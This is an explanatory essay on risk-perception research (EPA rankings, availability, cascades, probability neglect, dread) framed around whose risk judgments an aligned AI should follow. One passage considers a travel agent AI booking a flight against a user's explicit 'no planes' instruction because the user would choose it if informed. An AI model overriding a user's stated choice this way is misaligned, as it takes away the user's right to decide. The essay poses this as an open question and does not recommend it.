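# Whose risk judgments should an aligned AI follow when public perceptions are biased?

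## What is the question, and where would an AI meet it?

People do not fear hazards in proportion to the harm they do. Psychologists study this mismatch in research on risk perception, which is a person's belief or feeling about how likely and how serious a harm is. Governments have long had to decide whether to spend money on the hazards voters fear or on those that make them ill. AI developers now face a similar choice because their systems give advice, make purchases and help officials set priorities. An AI is aligned, roughly, if it does what the people it serves want. When what they want rests partly on a mistake about risk, it is unclear whether the AI should follow what they want now or what they would want if the mistake were corrected.

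A well-known measurement of the mismatch comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, had about 75 senior managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems, from global warming to leaking underground tanks. They judged each problem on four scales: cancer, other harm to health, harm to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to crops and buildings. The results came out in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, then set its rankings beside polls that the Roper Organization had run between 1984 and 1986, in an article for EPA Journal (1987). Some of the pairings look like this:

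| Problem | The public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA task force |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and hazardous waste | 1st (high) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3rd (high) | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4th (high) | High to medium |
| Oil tanker spills | 5th (medium) | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Exposure to chemicals at work | 6th (medium) | High for health |
| Indoor air pollution | 10th (low) | High for health |
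| Chemicals in consumer products | 11th (low) | High for health |
| Global warming | 15th (low) | High for ecology and welfare, low for health |

The two groups agreed on outdoor air but were far apart on much of the rest, and a later poll showed the same pattern. *Comparing perceptions of risk* reports that in March 1990, 66 percent of Americans called hazardous waste sites "very serious" and 58 percent said the same of radioactive waste. Only 22 percent said so of indoor air pollution, and 17 percent of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses. *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure* records that EPA's staff had put indoor radon at the top of their list of cancer risks, alongside workplace carcinogens.

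EPA's spending followed the public's list of risks. Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990 that EPA was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup in 1987 and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. Congress, rather than EPA, had determined this split by passing a law for each risk that worried voters. One EPA official told Roberts that only about 5 percent of the budget was truly flexible. William Reilly, who took over the agency in 1989, repeated the task force's conclusion in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991): "EPA's priorities appear more closely aligned with public opinion than with estimated risk."

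This comparison is too rough to show that the public judged the risks badly. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the usual version, in which radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites were all among the public's top five health concerns, but EPA's experts rated none of them "high". He adds that the experts had not ranked radioactive waste or nuclear accidents at all, so the public could not have contradicted them on those two. GAO, Congress's audit office, published a similar pair of lists in *Environmental Protection* (1991) and noted that they are not directly comparable.

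The staff ranked only the risk that remained after existing controls, as EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) explains. A problem could therefore rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it, a possibility the task force itself raised, according to the newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News. The data were also thin. The staff relied on professional judgment where they had no numbers, and when outside scientists reviewed the work for Reilly, the panel on human health declined to produce its own ranking. The reviewers still thought the 1987 list was broadly right about which problems were big.

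Allen wrote in EPA Journal that the experts and the public "were answering somewhat different questions". The staff estimated harm to the whole country and deliberately left out most of the intangible features of a risk, such as whether it is voluntary, familiar or controllable. The people Roper polled had no instructions to do either. About 76 percent of them called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, yet only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health, so most of those who rated the problem so highly were not afraid for themselves. We can't tell from the poll whether they overestimated how many other people live near dumps, or knew roughly how few do and objected anyway to a company poisoning someone else's groundwater.

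EPA's scientific advisers described the same ambiguity in a passage that EPA Journal reprinted in 1991. They acknowledged that the public might change its mind if it knew more, but also that it might be reacting rationally to some quality of the risk that the experts had left out of their analysis. Anyone who proposes to correct the public or follow it needs to know which explanation applies.

### The vocabulary of risk

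The expected harm of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the expected harm is one death a year, the same as for a hazard that kills one person every year.

Two neighbours might both want the plant closed for different reasons. One believes the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. Her risk perception is off by a factor of ten. The other knows the odds exactly but would still rather live with one certain death a year than with a small chance of losing a thousand people at once. He differs in his risk attitude, which is how willing he is to accept a gamble, given what he believes about its odds and outcomes. Both sign the same petition, so their signatures don't show which of them has misjudged the odds.

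A bias is an error that leans predictably in one direction. For instance, people tend to overrate dangers they can easily picture, and they can ignore how likely an outcome is if it is horrible enough. When a pollster averages the answers of thousands of people, random errors partly cancel but biases remain, so a large majority can be wrong in the same direction.

Economists put a value on safety through willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Say that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year from a contaminant in their water, and that each would pay up to $100 to be rid of it. Removing the contaminant prevents one expected death, and the group would pay $10 million for it. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million:

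$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in the probability of death}} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10{,}000{,}000$$

The $10 million is the sum of many small payments for small changes in the odds of dying. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that amount. Agencies use figures like this in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money.

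The same example shows how a factual error can get into what looks like a statement of value. Suppose the 100,000 people wrongly believe that their chance of dying is 1 in 10,000. If they care about their lives as much as before, each will now pay about $1,000, or $100 million in total. Should the water authority spend up to the $100 million its customers would pay, or only up to the $10 million they would pay if they knew the odds?

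Sunstein sorts answers to questions like this into two camps. Technocrats think risk regulation should follow scientific evidence and expert analysis when the public is mistaken. They grant that science leaves gaps and cannot settle policy alone, but when a dispute is about facts, they would educate people rather than act on their errors. Populists think policy should reflect what citizens fear and value, not the views of an expert elite. They think ordinary people's intuitions matter in their own right in a democracy, and they point out that scientists are fallible too.

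### What an AI could defer to

A homeowner campaigns to have an old waste dump two miles away dug up, but has never tested the basement for radon. In a case like this, an AI meant to serve people faithfully might follow at least three things.

The homeowner's expressed preference is whatever they say, vote for or choose now, including any errors behind it. They want the dump gone and are not thinking about the basement. What people express can depend heavily on how someone asks, so this candidate may not be the easiest to apply, even though it seems to require only listening. In 1990 Roper asked one national sample about "solid waste created by people's litter and trash", and 51 percent called it very serious. When it asked another sample about "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry", 31 percent did. Roper's pollsters, writing in EPA Journal, regarded these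 as two descriptions of one problem.

A fact-corrected preference is what a person would want if their factual beliefs matched the best evidence and their values stayed the same. Correcting the facts changes some preferences a great deal and leaves others unchanged. After seeing measurements for both hazards, the homeowner might buy a radon kit. They might still want the dump dug up because a company put it there without asking anyone, an objection that doesn't depend on the measurements.

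An idealized preference is what a person would want if they were fully informed, rational and reflective, so their values may change too. After long thought, the homeowner might decide that a cancer from a naturally occurring gas is as bad as one from corporate negligence and stop caring who is to blame, or they might come to care more. An AI that acts on an idealized preference relies on a prediction of what the homeowner would want after reflection they have not done, and the actual homeowner may not recognise the result as theirs.

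Deference also comes in different kinds, which arguments about risk tend to confuse. A doctor whose patient refuses a vaccine because he thinks it is dangerous could defer to him in three ways. If she deferred to his beliefs, she would revise her own estimate of the danger to match his. If she deferred to his values, she would keep her estimate but base her advice on how much he minds a side effect compared with the disease. If she deferred to his right to decide, she would not give him the vaccine, even if she thought he was wrong about the odds and had strange priorities. Most doctors respect the patient's right to decide without changing their own estimate of the danger.

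An AI can make the same separation. A system that acts on fact-corrected preferences defers to a person's values but not their beliefs. One that acts on idealized preferences does not fully defer even to the person's current values. A system can also carry out an expressed preference because it respects the person's right to decide, without pretending to share the belief behind it. That right is strongest when the risk falls on the person choosing, and weaker when it falls on others, such as a child or a town.

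### Three places where the question comes up

The simplest setting is a conversation. A parent reads the label on a loaf of bread, remembers a post saying that one of the preservatives causes cancer, and asks an AI assistant whether it is safe. In this example, regulators have approved the additive, and toxicologists see no good evidence of harm at the doses found in food. The parent wants to check a belief, so an answer that only repeated it would be useless. Whatever the assistant says, the parent still decides whether to serve the bread. But whether the preservative is "safe" depends on how small a risk is small enough, as well as on how small the risk is. A contributor to EPA Journal wrote in 1991 that even a flawless measurement of risk cannot define what risk is acceptable.

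The question gets harder when the AI acts on a user's behalf. An anxious user might give an AI agent access to a credit card and a calendar and ask it to arrange a visit to a sister 600 miles away, but to book "nothing dangerous", meaning no planes. Mile for mile, driving kills far more people than scheduled flights do. The agent could hire a car, as the user intended. It could book the flight, reasoning that a user who wants to avoid danger would choose to fly if they knew the figures, but the user would then spend two hours in the air terrified. Or it could ask. Asking is easy for one trip, but less practical for the dozens of small purchases an agent might make in a month, such as water filters and extended warranties, where it has to guess each time how worried the user is and whether the worry is justified.

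In the last setting there is no single user to ask. A state environment department gives an AI system its monitoring data, the relevant health studies and 40,000 public comments, and asks it to rank 30 hazards for next year's budget. This is close to what EPA's 75 staff did by hand. The commenters are not a fair sample of the people at risk, and a family breathing radon in its basement has probably not written in. If the system weights hazards by the number of complaints, it may well reproduce something like EPA's 1987 budget. If it counts only expected deaths and illnesses, it ignores whatever the commenters were objecting to on principle, and it does so for everyone in the state at once. A family living beside the dump has no way to opt out of the ranking comparable to the nervous traveller's option of cancelling the flight.

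## How and why do public risk judgments depart from the evidence?

Roper asked people how serious various problems were, and "serious" mixes facts with values. Factual errors are easier to detect when a question has a checkable answer. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease, and compared the answers with official statistics.

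Few people know what counts as a large number of deaths in a country of 205 million, so the researchers gave everyone one true figure to start from. They told 40 student volunteers that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told another 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the average estimates from the first group (geometric means, which keep a few wild guesses from dominating):

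| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 times too high |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 8 times too high |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4 times too high |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | Nearly right |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 2.5 times too low |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2 times too low |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 18 times too low |
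| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 20 times too low |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 28 times too low |

This group overestimated deaths from every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from every cause that killed more. They also gave very different estimates for causes with similar death tolls. Their estimate for homicide was four times their estimate for diabetes, although diabetes killed twice as many people.

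The students guessed less than half the true number of homicides and about a seventh of the cancer deaths, so it would have been false to tell them that they exaggerated the number of murders. Later writers often misreport the homicide result. Sunstein, for instance, lists homicide and cancer among the causes that people "significantly overestimated". Lichtenstein and colleagues called these causes overestimated relative to a curve they had fitted to all the answers. The students estimated about 4,000 deaths for a typical cause as common as homicide, and twice that for homicide itself.

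The size of the errors also depends on the starting figure. Students who were given 1,000 electrocution deaths as a starting figure estimated 88 deaths from botulism and 1,019 from diabetes, while the other group estimated 379 and 2,138. Both groups ranked the causes of death in almost the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single estimate.

The researchers tested whether people knew which causes of death were more common. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American. The students got 71 percent right and the League members, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed people in town, got 77 percent. Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they also made some large errors.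 Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only about a fifth of each group picked stroke.

### Vivid deaths or noisy guesses?

Lichtenstein and colleagues blamed many of these errors on the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a few years earlier. People asked whether murder or suicide is more common rarely know the figures, so they judge by how many cases they can recall or how easily cases come to mind. This usually works because common events leave more memories, but it fails when cases are memorable for some other reason, such as heavy news coverage.

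News coverage did not reflect how often different causes killed people. Over 184 days, the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was the more common cause. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. People also tended to give estimates above the fitted curve for causes that appeared often in the paper. Explaining to students how publicity and memorable cases mislead people did little to improve their estimates. When researchers asked students to improve on earlier wrong answers, 54 percent of the new answers were better among those who got the explanation, compared with 52 percent among those who did not.

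Part of the pattern may come from regression to the mean rather than from memory or newspapers. When two quantities are imperfectly related, an extreme value of one tends to go with a less extreme value of the other. For example, very tall fathers have shorter sons on average, and very tall sons have shorter fathers on average, but neither fact means that families are shrinking.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found the same effect when they asked 45 people in Germany to estimate deaths from various causes. When they predicted the estimates from the true tolls, people seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, as in 1978. When they predicted the true tolls from the estimates, the pattern reversed. Because the apparent bias changes direction depending on which variable is used to predict the other, it is weak evidence that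 people's beliefs are distorted. Random error explains much of the pattern but not all of it, since the two curves were not perfect mirror images. For 77 percent of the pairs in their version of the "which kills more" test, random error alone predicted more wrong answers than people gave.

Their work also suggests that relying on availability needn't make people's judgments very inaccurate. They compared four accounts of how people reach these judgments, and two fitted about equally well. In one, a form of the availability heuristic, people count the deaths they can remember among family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they have a roughly accurate sense of how common each cause is, but their estimates shift towards the middle. The deaths people could recall from their own circles had a correlation of 0.87 with the national figures, against 0.43 for mentions in the press, though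 the gap nearly disappears when only the ranking of the causes is compared.

Regression to the mean cannot explain why people would give homicide a higher estimate than diabetes. If people do overestimate dramatic deaths, other studies should find the same bias. Pachur (2024) tested this in *The perception of dramatic risks* by sorting 39 of the original causes of death into dramatic and undramatic ones and reanalysing the 1978 data alongside later German and Swiss data. The media gave too much space to dramatic deaths in all three data sets, but people ranked dramatic causes too high only in 1978. The evidence favoured such an effect by about 8 to 1 in the 1978 data and favoured no effect by about 5 to 1 in each of the later sets.

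The phrase "unbiased minds" in Pachur's subtitle is too strong. When he added eight more sets of estimates, the combined result was inconclusive, and one of his two measures leaned very slightly towards an effect of drama. He also compared only rankings, so a person who put heart disease first but guessed a tenth of its death toll would count as accurate. It is well established that people's estimates contain large errors and that news coverage is lopsided. But the famous claim that people misjudge death tolls because they see so many murders on television is much less certain than its place in textbooks suggests.

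### How a fear spreads

The people in these studies answered alone, but outside the laboratory people talk to each other about risks. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* that this talk can turn a small fear into a national one.

In an informational cascade, people take each other's alarm as evidence. For example, a chemical smell might come up through the drains on a street. The first resident has a child with a rash and concludes that the fumes are toxic. The second has no view but takes the first one's alarm as evidence. The third has lived there in good health for 20 years and is inclined to doubt it, but is swayed by two worried neighbours. By the time 20 people have signed a petition, they look like 20 independent witnesses, although nearly all of their confidence rests on one child's rash. Kuran and Sunstein stress that nobody in a cascade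 is irrational, because people who know little do well to learn from others.

The twenty-first resident thinks the claim is nonsense but signs anyway, because the neighbours would take doubt for indifference to sick children. When enough people do this, it becomes a reputational cascade. The two kinds of cascade reinforce each other, and availability speeds both up, because the more people talk about the fumes, the more easily everyone can recall an example and the more plausible the danger seems. Activists, companies and officials can start the process on purpose by publicizing a striking case, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do this availability entrepreneurs.

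Reputational cascades are a problem for anyone who wants to follow expressed preferences, because some of those preferences are insincere. An AI that read 40,000 public comments on a state's environmental budget would have trouble telling which were independent of one another, let alone which were honest.

The first case in the 1999 article is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump that began to leak in the 1970s. Residents organized, the press covered the story, and the government eventually moved hundreds of families out. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites nationwide. Kuran and Sunstein classify the episode among "costly availability errors". Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) repeats the popular version, in which officials had measured the leaks and found them too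 small to harm anyone.

Love Canal residents may have overestimated the danger, but their fear had some basis. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978 and advised pregnant women and small children to leave. Decades later, the state's follow-up studies found that former residents had about as much cancer overall as other New Yorkers, but that premature births had been more common than expected while families lived there.

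Kuran and Sunstein concede that publicity campaigns about dangers often bring neglected problems to light. Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, go further and argue that these campaigns do more good than harm. In their view, judging a danger by past cases is sensible when better data don't exist, and public alarm gets legislatures to act when they would otherwise wait indefinitely for scientific certainty. They credit such campaigns with Superfund, the ban on the pesticide DDT and the Oil Pollution Act that followed the Exxon Valdez spill.

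The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides chose their cases by outcome. Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares they consider mistaken, while Wilson and Fuchs picked laws they consider valuable. We can't estimate from either list how often cascades concern serious hazards. Economists have produced informational cascades in laboratory experiments, so the mechanism is real, but how much of public opinion about risk it explains is unknown. There are other social influences too, since people tend to accept factual claims that suit their view of how society should be ordered.

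### When the odds drop out

Besides misjudging how common a danger is, people can know the odds and give them little weight, which is called probability neglect. In the standard demonstration, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), students said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical electric shock that was painful but not dangerous. The median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. For a possible loss of $20, the medians were $1 and $18. The students adjusted their price to the odds far less for the shock than for the loss of money.

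Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation was that people with strong feelings about an outcome pay little attention to its probability. In another of their experiments, with 40 students, most preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had only a 1 percent chance. The Many Labs 2 project (2018) failed to replicate this result with around 7,000 people in many countries. Preferences barely differed between the certain and 1 percent conditions, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. The project didn't retest the shock experiment.

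In 2002, Sunstein ran a version closer to regulation, asking law students the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. Half of each group also read a description of the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. The median offer rose from $25 for the smaller risk to $100 for the larger with the plain description, but it was $100 for both risks with the gruesome description.

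If people offer roughly the same sum whatever the size of the risk, an agency that sets policy by willingness to pay has a serious problem. If they would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million. If they would also pay $100 to avoid a risk a tenth as large, the implied value is $100 million. The agency could get almost any value it likes by changing the size of the risk it asks about.

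Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, say the arsenic study found no variation at all across a tenfold change in risk. That description fits the medians better than the averages, which rose from about $133 to $241 even with the gruesome wording. They also report an experiment in which people demanded the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a shock as to accept a certain one.

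Some of this also has a more ordinary explanation. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed willingness-to-pay surveys in 1999 and found that people generally respond too little to the size of a small risk, whether or not anyone has frightened them. Most people have no feel for the difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in a million. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov showed in 2010 that people are less sensitive to probability when the prize or penalty isn't money, because it is harder to multiply a thing by a percentage than a sum of money.

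Emotion probably still has some effect. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz compared choices between drugs with unpleasant side effects and choices between sums of money that the same people had judged equally bad. People often reversed their choices from one setting to the other, and they paid less attention to the odds when choosing between drugs. There is good evidence that people underreact to differences between small probabilities, but less evidence that fear is the main reason.

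### Judging by feeling, and by rules of thumb

Feelings can also alter the risk estimate itself. People tend to think that risky technologies bring few benefits and that beneficial ones carry few risks. Yet society has little reason to tolerate something both dangerous and useless, so one might expect the riskier technologies in use to bring greater benefits. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether feelings explain this perception in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They gave people short texts about the risks or the benefits, but not both, of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives.

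People who read that a technology was very useful tended to rate it as safer, although they had learned nothing about its safety. Those who read that it was dangerous tended to rate it as less useful. The researchers concluded that people base both judgments on a general feeling of liking or disliking, which is called the affect heuristic. The inverse link between judged risk and benefit also grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as expected if they rely on feeling in place of analysis. Emir Efendić and colleagues later repeated the main experiment with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found that information about either risk or benefit changed judgments of the other.

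How much affect shapes risk judgments depends on the question people are asked. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared affect with availability as an explanation for these judgments. The cases people remembered from their own circles better predicted their estimates of how many people a hazard kills. Dread mattered more when they judged which hazard posed the higher risk, or how much public money the government should spend to prevent a death from a hazard. For the spending question, they had to imagine exactly one death a year from each cause, so those who gave more to one cause than another were not simply misjudging how common it was. Slovic's wider research on the qualities that make a hazard frightening leaves open whether that extra money reflects a mistake.

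Some errors look more like a mistaken theory of how chemicals work. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic asked toxicologists and members of the public whether they agreed with a series of statements, including that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe and that anyone exposed to one is likely to get cancer. Sunstein reports that pluralities or majorities of the public agreed with statements like these, while most toxicologists rejected them, usually by overwhelming margins.

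Sunstein attributes the public's answers to three beliefs: that a substance is either safe or dangerous, that natural things are safer than industrial ones, and that zero risk is achievable. The first belief would lead the parent with the loaf of bread to ignore the dose, which is most of what a toxicologist would consider. Sunstein grants that sorting things into safe and dangerous works well enough in ordinary life, where people mainly need to know whether to eat something.

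Still, the survey overstates how much the public gets wrong. One of its statements, that all use of prescription drugs must be risk-free, is an unreasonable demand rather than a factual claim, so toxicologists have no special authority to call it false. The experts also had their own slant, since those who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Sunstein replies that this gap was small compared with the one between toxicologists and everyone else, and he is surely right when the question is whether dose matters.

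### Driving after September 2001

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while, and some of them drove instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 additional people had died on the roads, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. In 2006 he extended the count to a full year and estimated roughly 1,500 additional deaths. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) adjusted for weather and other influences on crashes, and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total.

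In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Jenny Su and colleagues disputed this explanation. They found no unusual rise in the distance Americans drove. Traffic deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, where there were also signs of more drunk and drugged driving, so they suspected that distress had made people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 with figures for each state. Driving had increased most near New York and in states with plenty of highways and cars, and traffic deaths had risen most where driving had increased most.

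Avoiding planes after the September 11 attacks probably killed some people, but the number is uncertain because estimates range from 350 to 2,300 and cover different periods. Not all of the extra driving was a misjudgment, since airports had long security queues and airlines had cut flights. In October 2001 nobody could look up the chance of another hijacking, but travellers could have looked up the danger of driving. Few of them seem to have worried about it, although road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans every year.

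### The risks people overlook

Hertwig and colleagues quote William Simpson, the medical officer of health for Aberdeen, who complained in 1882 that the public feared the wrong diseases. Measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever did the most harm in his city, but people thought little of them. "Their very frequency makes them less dreaded," he wrote. People were terrified instead of diseases that arrived unexpectedly and soon passed.

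Familiarity can lead people to underestimate a danger. When people know someone with asthma or diabetes, that person is usually alive. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people therefore confuse the chance that someone with the disease dies of it with the disease's share of all deaths. Diabetes can kill a small fraction of the people who have it and still kill 39,000 Americans a year, because so many people have it. Diseases like this also kill one person at a time, so newspapers have little reason to report the deaths. Young people, like the Oregon students, may not yet know anyone who has died of a stroke.

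People also pay less attention to a hazard when it hasn't occurred recently. Sunstein, drawing on Slovic, notes that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. Justin Gallagher's *Learning About an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that across the United States, purchases of flood insurance rose by about 9 percent in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to their earlier level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. This is some of the best evidence for availability, because people were spending their own money. It also suggests that the media influence what people do about a hazard more than Pachur's results would imply they influence estimates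 of death tolls.

Small risks that people run over and over are another blind spot. Slovic and his colleagues worked through the example of seat belts in 1978. At the time, a car trip in the United States had about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of killing a given traveller, which hardly seems worth the trouble of a buckle. But a person might take 40,000 trips in a lifetime:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000}\approx 0.011$$

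The lifetime chance of dying in a car is slightly more than 1 in 100. When researchers gave people the figures for a single trip, 54 percent favoured a law requiring seat belts or similar protection. When they gave people the lifetime figures, 78 percent did. Both groups had correct information, so an AI trying to work out what someone would prefer if they knew the facts about seat belts would have to decide which of these figures to use.

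People also tend to believe that they are at less risk than others. Neil Weinstein and colleagues surveyed New Jersey residents about radon in the 1980s and found that they tended to think their own homes were at less risk than their neighbours'. This can't be true on average, but it gives people who don't want to test their homes a reason not to. Such optimism may explain why some people who know about a risk don't act on it.

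Smoking is the most disputed example. Slovic lists it with radon and driving without a seat belt as a danger that society plays down. But in *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), Kip Viscusi reported that Americans thought, on average, that 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average among smokers was 37. He put the real figure at 5 to 10. Slovic objected that this was the wrong question, because many young smokers accept that smoking kills people but expect to quit before it harms them, and underestimate how hard that will be. Both findings can be true. If so, an AI that corrected only the lung cancer figure would make smoking look safer to people who are already too relaxed about it.

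Indifference can spread in the same way as alarm. If none of the neighbours has tested for radon, a newcomer reasonably infers that there is nothing to test for and doesn't test either, adding to the number who haven't. Sunstein calls this an "unavailability cascade". Governments can also misjudge risks. Pachur and colleagues point to the levees around New Orleans, on which officials were unwilling to spend enough before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, while the public was unconcerned. For the opposite error they cite Germany, which in 2011 was preparing to destroy 16 million doses of swine flu vaccine, worth €250 million, that it had bought two years earlier amid fears of a pandemic. The vaccine is the less convincing example, since a government that buys protection against a plausible disaster will usually end up not needing it.

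## Is dread a mistake or a value?

Someone who thinks botulism kills hundreds of Americans a year is wrong about the facts, but someone who knows that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year and still fears it more than driving may not be making a mistake. Psychologists call this extra fear dread. People feel it about harms that seem gruesome, catastrophic or uncontrollable, and the expected number of deaths doesn't fully explain it. An AI that acted on fact-corrected preferences would disregard dread that rests on errors but would have to respect dread that expresses a value, even if that meant saving fewer lives.

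### Measuring dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a method for studying what makes people call something risky. They asked 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group scored the risks, giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Another group scored the benefits in the same way.

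Everyone then rated the hazards on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can control it, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how new it is. They also covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Slovic calls this approach the psychometric paradigm.

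Ratings on the nine scales overlap heavily, since people tend to describe new hazards as poorly understood too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scores with a few that carry most of the same information, and found that two factors were enough. Psychologists now call one "dread", which combines gut fear with catastrophe, lack of control and likely death. The other, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects.

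Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, put the same 30 hazards to 75 Americans whom they had recruited online in 2013. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the nine scales. These are some of the average scores:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Involuntary (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Dread (1–7) |
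|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Surgery | 45 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The two factors predict how risky people think a hazard is fairly well. Fox-Glassman and Weber's best-fitting formula, in which an average hazard scores zero on both factors, is

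$$\text{perceived risk} \approx 35.3 + 4.4 \times \text{dread} - 4.5 \times \text{unknown}$$

It accounts for about 60 percent of the differences between hazards. The minus sign is surprising because it means people rated well-understood hazards as riskier. The list of hazards may partly explain this, since the least understood items included food colouring and preservatives, which few people thought were deadly.

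The factors are much worse at predicting how much risk people will accept, accounting for only about a fifth of the differences. In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the hazards they considered riskiest. By 2013 that link had nearly disappeared. Handguns got the highest risk score, yet the average answer was to leave their risk about where it was. People wanted police work, by contrast, to be at least 12 times safer. The average can hide sharp disagreement about guns, but officials still can't tell how much the public wants done about a hazard just from knowing that people find it frightening.

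Averages also make the two factors look clearer than they are. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including newer ones such as global warming and fake news. They found the same two factors in the averages but only modest support for them in individual answers. Dread and the unknown therefore describe the public's fears better than those of any one user of an AI assistant.

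### Slovic's "rival rationality"

Slovic argued from this research that experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also ask whether a hazard could kill many at once, whether those at risk agreed to it and can control it, whether the risk is fairly shared, and whether it will fall on future generations. As he put it, "riskiness means more to people than 'expected number of fatalities'". He called the two ways of thinking "rival rationalities" and said that each side should respect the other's intelligence.

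His group's *Rating the Risks* (1979) had compared experts in risk assessment with students, League members and members of a business club. The experts' scores matched annual death tolls so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to death tolls. League members and students considered nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, but the experts rated it far lower.

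Sunstein doubts that this shows a richer way of thinking. The researchers chose the scales about consent and future generations and asked people to fill them in, and nobody in these studies raised those concerns unprompted. A person who already fears pesticides will probably rate them badly on any unpleasant-sounding scale, so the ratings may be a result of the fear instead of its cause.

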